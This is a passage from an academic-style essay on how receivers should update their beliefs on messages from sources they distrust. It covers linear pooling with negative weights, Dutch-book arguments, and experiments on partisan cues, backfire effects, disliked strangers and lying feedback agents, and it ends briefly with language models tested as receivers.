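*Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) shows that averaging opinions with a linear pool can still correspond to Bayes' theorem. This holds when the decision maker can specify only the average of what an expert will say, and the pooling formula meets a consistency condition.

The form of the rule for one source follows from the constraint on expected posteriors. If the receiver knows only the average message, μ, its formula has to balance for every pattern of messages with that average, and only a straight line does. The line must also return the prior when the message is exactly μ. With p for the prior and q for the message, this gives:

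new probability = p + λ(q − μ)

Here λ is the source's weight. Ordinary averaging replaces μ with p in the same formula, so it compares the message with the receiver's own opinion when it should compare it with the message the receiver expected.

The weight λ can be negative. Easwaran and colleagues note that Genest and Schervish explore weights outside the usual range from 0 to 1. A negative weight is right if the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to state higher probabilities for H when H is false than when H is true. The size of λ is limited because the new probability must stay between 0 and 1 for every message the source might send. A receiver who respects this limit never gets a negative probability, so they don't need Allahverdyan and Galstyan's absolute values.

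In the next table, the receiver starts at 0.7 and expects the source to say 0.2 on average.

| Message | Weight 0.1, compared with expectation | Weight 0.1, ordinary averaging | Weight −0.2, compared with expectation | Weight −0.2, ordinary averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

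Ordinary averaging is 0.05 too low in every row with the positive weight and 0.10 too high in every row with the negative weight. A bookmaker with suitable side bets could collect exactly 5p in the first case and 10p in the second, whatever the source said.

The message of 0.5 raises the receiver's belief above 0.7, even though the message is lower than 0.7 and the receiver gives the source a small *positive* weight. This happens because the source usually says 0.2, so 0.5 is much higher than its usual message. As with the estate agent's lukewarm valuation, a belief can move away from the message without a negative weight.

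Romeijn proves a two-person version of the result and finds that averaging the source's opinion with the receiver's own agrees with conditioning only if the receiver's opinion is also what she expects to hear. He considers this condition natural between peers. If Raquel trusts Quassim and expected him to disagree with her, she should have changed her mind before he spoke. A receiver has no such reason to expect agreement from a propagandist, so the condition usually fails for distrusted sources.

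Under certain modelling assumptions, Romeijn also interprets the weight as the chance that the source says yes when the claim H is true minus the chance that it says yes when H is false. He applies this to sources that track the truth, but the arithmetic also works for a source that is more likely to say yes when H is false. Suppose a source says yes in 67% of cases where H is true and 77% of cases where H is false. A receiver with credence 0.7 in H expects a yes with probability 0.7, which matches its credence. Conditioning moves that credence to 0.67 after a yes and 0.77 after a no. Plain averaging, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, gives the same figures if the receiver puts a weight of 1.1 on its own credence and −0.1 on the source.

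This is the best case for the third view, but it holds for only one message. For the match to hold again, a receiver who has moved to a probability of 0.77 would need to expect a yes from the next source 77% of the time. If that source is independent and has the same habits, the receiver should expect a yes only 69% of the time.

### More possibilities and more sources

Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, argues that any single instance of averaging agrees with conditioning on some set of likelihoods. A critic therefore can't object to one step from 0.7 to 0.64 without knowing more about the source. But averaging can't reproduce every Bayesian update. In Steele's example, the receiver assigns three possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the source assigns them 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and a Bayesian could end with 1/3 for each. No single weight, positive or negative, gives that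 result, because the receiver would have to give the source a weight of 1/2 for the first possibility, 0 for the second and 1 for the third.

The difficulties grow when there are several witnesses. Two who reached their opinions separately should count for more than two who copied from each other, but fixed weights treat both pairs alike. Steele replies that the receiver can choose different weights for each group and subject, but she concedes that it isn't clear how to derive these weights from what the receiver knows about a group. She ends by proposing a role for weights that ordinary linear averaging can't fill.

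A stronger result holds for sources the receiver trusts. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, review work on people who start from the same prior, each learn something true in private, and then announce their new probabilities. In that setting, linear pooling with positive weights cannot match conditioning except in trivial cases. Suppose one engineer has seen the order keeping the bridge shut and gives a probability of 0 that it will open, while another knows only that the repairs are on schedule and gives 0.9. Anyone who trusts both should go to 0, but an equal average gives 0.45.

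Baccelli and Stewart show that geometric pooling can pass this test, because if one person gives a possibility zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero. This is an advantage only if the zero is based on a fact. Their result is therefore a reason not to average the probabilities of honest experts, but it doesn't justify pooling geometrically with a propagandist.

In this setting, the receiver's own opinion can also get a negative weight. Romeijn reports a result by the statistician Philip Dawid and colleagues that a decision maker who defers to experts in this way can't give her own opinion a positive weight. Suppose she and two experts all start at 0.7, and separate evidence takes each expert to 0.8. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 12/7, and applying both to the original odds gives 0.87. To get 0.87 as a weighted average of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, she would have to give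 her own opinion a weight of about −0.73. The negative weight stops her from counting her prior too often, since both experts' figures already include it. It doesn't mean she distrusts herself, so the sign of a weight in an average is a poor guide to anyone's honesty.

### A receiver without likelihoods

Defenders of shortcuts can accept all this and reply that most receivers can't condition anyway. Easwaran and colleagues, who treat conditioning as the standard, describe how fast the task grows. If a person has opinions on two propositions and meets one colleague whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/4, the colleague could hold any of 35 combinations of opinion, and the person needs probabilities for 140 possibilities. With two colleagues whose probabilities are multiples of 1/10, she needs more than 300,000. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university also has no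 prior view of what that professor was likely to think.

A bookmaker also has trouble with a receiver who has no probabilities for the messages, because that receiver won't offer a price for the side bet on what the source will say. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has also argued that a person who follows no fixed rule escapes the argument, because the bookmaker can't predict what probabilities that person will adopt. This defence is less useful to supporters of weighting, since they propose a fixed formula.

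Part of the constraint applies even without likelihoods. Suppose the receiver knows only that a propagandist will say something between 0.05 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.1, linear pooling will move its belief to between 0.635 and 0.66. Every possible result is below the prior of 0.7, so the bookmaker can sell the receiver a £1 bet at 70p and buy it back for a profit of at least 4p, whatever the message. With Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule and ε at 1.2, every result is above 0.74, and the bookmaker makes at least 4p by trading the other way. A receiver can check for this in its head by asking whether everything the source might plausibly say would push its belief in the same direction. If so, it should either have moved already or not move now.

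When the possible results lie on both sides of the prior, this simple trade can't exploit a receiver without likelihoods, and the only objection to a shortcut is that it may be inaccurate. The average message is much easier to estimate than a full set of likelihoods. A regular reader of a partisan newspaper will have a fair idea of its usual position and can subtract that from today's before giving the difference any weight. For a stranger, even the average is a guess, and the best protection is a weight close to zero, because the expected error is the size of the weight times the gap between the receiver's opinion and the average message. At a weight of 0.01, a propagandist who always says 0.1 costs the receiver 0.6p in the pound, provided the receiver doesn't update again when the same message is repeated.

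## Do receivers move away from sources they distrust?

An experiment that records only people's beliefs before and after a message can show how they changed, but not whether the change was reasonable. Suppose two receivers both raise their probability of H from 0.7 to 0.78 after a source denies H. If the first thinks the source is probably an informed liar and the second thinks it is guessing, the first receiver's change is reasonable and the second's is a mistake.

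The researcher can do better by also asking each person how likely they thought the message was if H is true and if H is false, then comparing their update with Bayes' rule. This checks whether people are consistent with their own view of the source but not whether that view is accurate, so someone who mistakes an honest opponent for a liar can still pass.

Experimenters also have to distinguish a message that fails to persuade from one that moves belief the other way. Suppose a trusted source's denial lowers people's belief in a claim from 0.7 to 0.5, while a distrusted source's denial lowers it only to 0.65. Credibility affected the size of the change, but both groups moved towards the source's position.

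Much of the research on credibility only compares the effects of credible sources with those of sources with little credibility. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (2010), combined 54 data sets in which people read a persuasive message from one or the other. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, the average difference in attitude change immediately after the message was 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. The difference could be the same size whether the distrusted sources persuaded people slightly, had no effect or moved people away from the position they argued for. To detect movement away, a study must measure what people believed before the message, or what similar people believe without it.

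### Policies backed by a distrusted politician

Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, found a clear case of people moving away from a source they distrusted. In the summer of 2015, he recruited 252 American voters online, most of them Democrats, and had them read ten short dialogues. In each, one speaker says she has no idea whether a policy is good or bad, and the other replies that a named presidential candidate has publicly supported or attacked it. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the policy was to be good. The dialogues never described the policy, so participants could judge it only by the candidate's position.

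Participants trusted Bernie Sanders most, and on average they rated a policy 65 when he supported it and 37 when he attacked it. They trusted Donald Trump least, and for him the pattern was reversed, with an average of 31 after his support and 64 after his attack. Madsen assumed that everyone started at 50 and did not measure it, but the reversal doesn't depend on the starting point because it compares ratings after Trump's support with ratings after his attack.

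Madsen also asked how likely different kinds of politician would be to support a policy if it were good and if it were bad. These were the average answers, with the likelihood ratio that each pair implies:

| Kind of politician | Chance of supporting a good policy | Chance of supporting a bad policy | Likelihood ratio for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
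| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.25 |

Participants in Madsen's study rated Trump's trustworthiness at 18 out of 100 and his political expertise at 20, on average. Treating these averages as independent probabilities implies that he would support 29% of good policies and 63% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a receiver whose confidence that a policy is good starts at 50 should drop to 31 if Trump supports it and rise to 66 if he attacks it. These predictions are very close to the 31 and 64 that Madsen observed.

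Madsen's model accounted for 82% of the variation in the candidates' average ratings, with no settings adjusted to fit the data. For individual participants' ratings, it accounted for only 46% of the variation after support and 32% after an attack. Some participants answered 50 to every question about likelihoods or gave the chances the wrong way round.

The averages also nearly meet the requirement that possible posteriors average to the prior. On the figures above, Trump would support 46% of policies, so the weighted average is 0.46 × 31 + 0.54 × 64, or about 49. These participants counted Trump's attack on a policy in its favour and his support against it, rather than treating everything he said as evidence for their own side.

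The bottom row of the table is odd, though. A source needs knowledge to reverse the truth, so an untrustworthy politician with no expertise should have a ratio close to 1, but participants gave this politician the lowest ratio. They may have been thinking about values. A politician who wants different things from a voter will often support policies the voter considers bad, without intending to deceive. That would justify moving away from the politician's position on whether a policy is good, but not on whether a bridge will reopen. Participants may also have marked the politician down twice, once for each bad quality.

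In a second study, 511 people heard from Sanders and Jeb Bush one after the other. The model accounted for 69% of the variation in the averages but less than 20% of the variation between individuals. When both men supported the policy, swapping their order changed the final rating by an average of 12 points, whereas conditioning on fixed likelihoods would give the same rating in either order. Madsen suggests that people gave extra weight to whichever candidate they heard last.

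### An accusation and its correction

People can also lose trust in a source while moving their beliefs towards what it says. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), gave 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a story about Henry Light, a fictional politician seeking re-election. A prosecutor accuses Light of taking a bribe, and later a second prosecutor says he did not. Some readers were told that Light was a Democrat, some that he was a Republican, and the rest were not told his party.

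The accusation raised belief in the bribe by 7 to 9 points out of 100, whether Light belonged to the reader's party, the other party or neither. After the second prosecutor's denial, belief returned roughly to where it had started. Readers thought the bribe more likely when Light belonged to the other party, but his party made no detectable difference to how far either message moved them.

Readers rated the accuser as less reliable than prosecutors in general, by 18 points when Light shared their party and by 10 when he belonged to the other one. Sanna and colleagues say readers may have been trying to discredit someone who attacked their own side, though they note that the accusation was also more surprising in that case. The first explanation is less convincing because the gap was also 18 points in the version without a party. Readers seem to have been lenient towards the accuser when Light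 belonged to the other party, and no harsher than usual when he shared theirs.

Conditioning can justify both the fall in trust and the rise in belief, as with the claim that the Earth is flat. Sanna and colleagues also asked each reader for the likelihoods they had in mind. After the accusation, readers had changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required given their own likelihoods. After the correction, average beliefs matched the rule's predictions, and individual beliefs correlated with those predictions at 0.51. As the researchers acknowledge, readers saw both prosecutors as fairly reliable. So the experiment is a weak test of how people treat a source they distrust from the start.

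### The search for a backfire effect

The best-known claims that receivers move away from a message concern corrections. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction that said it had not.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find such backfire effects. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no backlash even among people whose views the evidence contradicted.

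A review the same year by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer concluded that backfire effects are not robust, and that unreliable measurement is one obstacle to studying them. If people's answers drift at random by a few points between two surveys, about half of those whose answers changed will have moved further from the sender's position, even if the message had no effect. A researcher who looks at a single question or a small subgroup can easily mistake this for a backfire.

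These failures are good evidence against a general tendency to reject unwelcome information, but weaker evidence about how people respond to sources they distrust. Many of the experiments used news reports, research findings or official figures, which gave readers little reason to suspect that the source knew the truth and was lying about it. A Bayesian agent would not move away from the message in those cases either.

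One field experiment did use sources that its participants had reason to distrust. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other political side, though participants didn't know this when they signed up. Before and after the month, everyone answered ten questions about social policy, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

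Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a change that could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every weekly question about the messages.

The rise in the estimate from 0.12 to 0.60 isn't separate evidence that closer attention drove people further away. The 0.60 estimate is for the 53 of 316 Republicans in the treatment group who followed the account most closely. The method attributes the whole group's change to those 53, on the assumption that the account affected nobody else. The estimate would therefore grow even if reading more of the messages made no difference.

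Bail and colleagues also couldn't identify what caused the change. Chen and Zaman suggest that participants were correcting for the sources' bias, but seeing more political content of any kind, or disliking political elites, might have had the same effect. The scale measures general policy views, and nobody knows how far a month of assorted messages should have moved those views.

Other field experiments have not found the same pattern. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a study of 23,377 American users during the 2020 presidential election. The researchers cut what these users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, so they saw more from the other side. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on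 digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced hostility between supporters of different parties.

The choice of source may explain some of this disagreement. A partisan news outlet still has to report some facts, so a reader may reasonably treat it as biased. The same reader has more reason to suspect deception in a rival politician's posts. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of source directly.

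### Disliked strangers

Many of the opinion models described under the third view assume that people move away from those they disagree with or dislike. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested both assumptions at the University of Groningen.

In their first study, 89 students rated their opinions on a range of issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one stranger's opinion at a time and could revise their own. The further away the stranger's opinion was, the further they moved towards it. According to the researchers' fitted curve, students who began 50 points from the stranger moved about 10 points closer, and those who began 80 points away moved about 17.

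Both figures are about a fifth of the gap, which is what linear pooling gives with a self-weight of 0.8. They also cast doubt on one of the conditions behind Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule, that a very distant opinion should have almost no effect.

Students whose opinion already matched the stranger's moved away from it by about four points on average. This is weak evidence of repulsion, because any change from that starting point is a move away. The shift may reflect a wish to be different, or only that people don't give the same answer twice.

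The second study had 100 students, who exchanged opinions with a real partner over a computer. In some rounds, the researchers first tried to make the partner unlikeable. They revealed that the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed the student in a game, or had chosen to send an insulting message. This table shows how students responded when they saw the partner's opinion:

| | No attempt to create dislike | After an attempt to create dislike |
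|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. But the attempt to create dislike only lowered the average liking score from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still above neutral. The study shows that mild irritation doesn't make people move away from a source, but it didn't test real hostility.

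Dislike is also different from distrust. Cheating in a game doesn't suggest that someone holds reversed opinions about public policy, so a receiver who conditions has little reason to move away from the cheater's views. Takács and colleagues chose issues without objectively correct answers and deliberately kept credibility out of the design. Their results count against repulsion as a general law of opinion, but they don't show how people would treat someone they believed to be lying.

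### Rival parties

Party labels come closer to distrust, since many partisans suspect the other side's motives. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published an experiment in which American partisans read arguments about policy, sometimes along with the news that their own party's leader took the opposite position. The leader's position often had a large effect on what people thought, but it did not make them less receptive to the arguments. People appear to have added the two pieces of evidence, as a receiver who conditions on both would. *Updating amidst Disagreement* similarly reports that partisans who know their own party's view still take the other side's position into account, at least when they can rate a policy on a continuous scale.

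In these studies, an opposing leader competes with an argument. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) made the opponent the speaker. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue they cared about and write down their position. Each participant then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant's position.

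Neither the chatbot's party nor its position detectably affected participants' views on the issue. A chatbot that spoke for the other party and disagreed with participants failed to persuade them, but it didn't push them further away. They probably had little room to move further, because they were rating their agreement with a summary of a view they had just expressed. The chatbot also had instructions to stay civil, and participants knew it wasn't a real member of either party.

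Participants did change their minds about the parties. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party placed that party's supporters 11 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did. Those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party placed their own side about 5 points further away. Only the second effect was still detectable at least four weeks later.

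Participants had learned something from the conversations about who holds which views, but almost nothing about the issue. This response is sensible if they treated the chatbot as informative about the party it spoke for, but less so if it gave them good arguments they hadn't heard before. The experiment can't show which of these happened.

### Feedback from known liars

Pilditch, Madsen and Custers (2019), in *False prophets and Cassandra's curse*, point out that receivers can judge a report by the credibility of its source or by testing it against first-hand evidence. Participants in political experiments can seldom test reports this way, and researchers can't tell them exactly how often a politician lies. In a gambling task, researchers can set in advance how often the source lies.

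In the main experiment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines. One paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Players never saw whether they had won. Instead, one of three computerised agents told them. The researchers had explained beforehand that one agent always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one did so 50% of the time.

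Suppose a player has never tried a machine and considers every payout rate equally probable, so the expected rate is 0.50. Conditioning on a reported win from the agent that never lies should raise the expected rate to 0.67. The same report from the 75% agent should raise it from 0.50 to 0.58. The 50% agent is no more accurate than a coin toss, so its report should leave the expected rate at 0.50.

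Players learned most from the agent that never lied. They were more likely to choose the same machine again after a reported win than after a reported loss, and this effect, in log-odds, was 1.41 for the truthful agent, 0.49 for the 75% agent and 0.25 for the 50% agent. The 50% agent's feedback was worthless, but it still changed players' chance of repeating a choice by about five percentage points and made their choices slightly less accurate.

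*Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports an earlier experiment, with 104 players and four agents, that found no evidence of players learning from the 50% agent. One positive result and one null result don't establish that people generally fail to ignore worthless sources, even though the positive result came from the larger main experiment. The researchers had told players that this agent lied half the time, but not that this made it no better than a coin toss. Players in the main experiment behaved roughly as if it told the truth slightly more than half the time.

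The direction of the error matters for the third view. When an agent lied half the time, players on average leaned towards believing what it said, even though such an agent sounds like a liar and might have tempted them to believe the opposite. But no agent lied more than half the time, so the experiment didn't test whether players would believe the opposite of what a source said if it usually lied.

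Two other findings are hard to explain by Bayesian conditioning. Reported wins from the two unreliable agents made players favour a machine, but reported losses from the same agents had no reliable effect. Players may have believed good news and dismissed bad news as lies. The researchers found that a habit of repeating earlier choices can produce a similar pattern, though it probably doesn't explain all of the effect. Players also gave the truthful agent's report more weight when the previous report about the same pair of machines had come from the 50% agent, even though the truthful agent was always accurate.

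*Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* describes a similar task with sources that were biased towards good news, biased towards bad news or unbiased. Participants worked out which source was which and adjusted for the bias when they used the feedback.

### Language models as receivers

In 2025, Addison Wu and colleagues tested language models as receivers in several experiments that psychologists had designed for people, in which an adviser may have something to gain. The models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do, and in line with a rational model of the adviser's motives. Their judgements of real sponsored adverts followed the rational model less closely, partly because the adverts contained other, distracting details. Instructions that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought these judgements closer to the rational model.

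*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studied a memory system for language-model agents that stores probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. When the system gave every statement the same reliability, it did slightly worse in a simulation than keeping the latest statement, scoring 67 out of 100 against 74. Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "maybe". Singh tested this on 60 invented scenarios in which statements about a person conflicted or went out of date. Where confident speakers were usually right, the system always identified the current fact, compared with 67% of the time for keeping the latest statement and 90% for a language model that read everything. Where the false statements were the confident ones, the system was wrong every time, because its likelihoods treated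 confident statements as more likely to be true.
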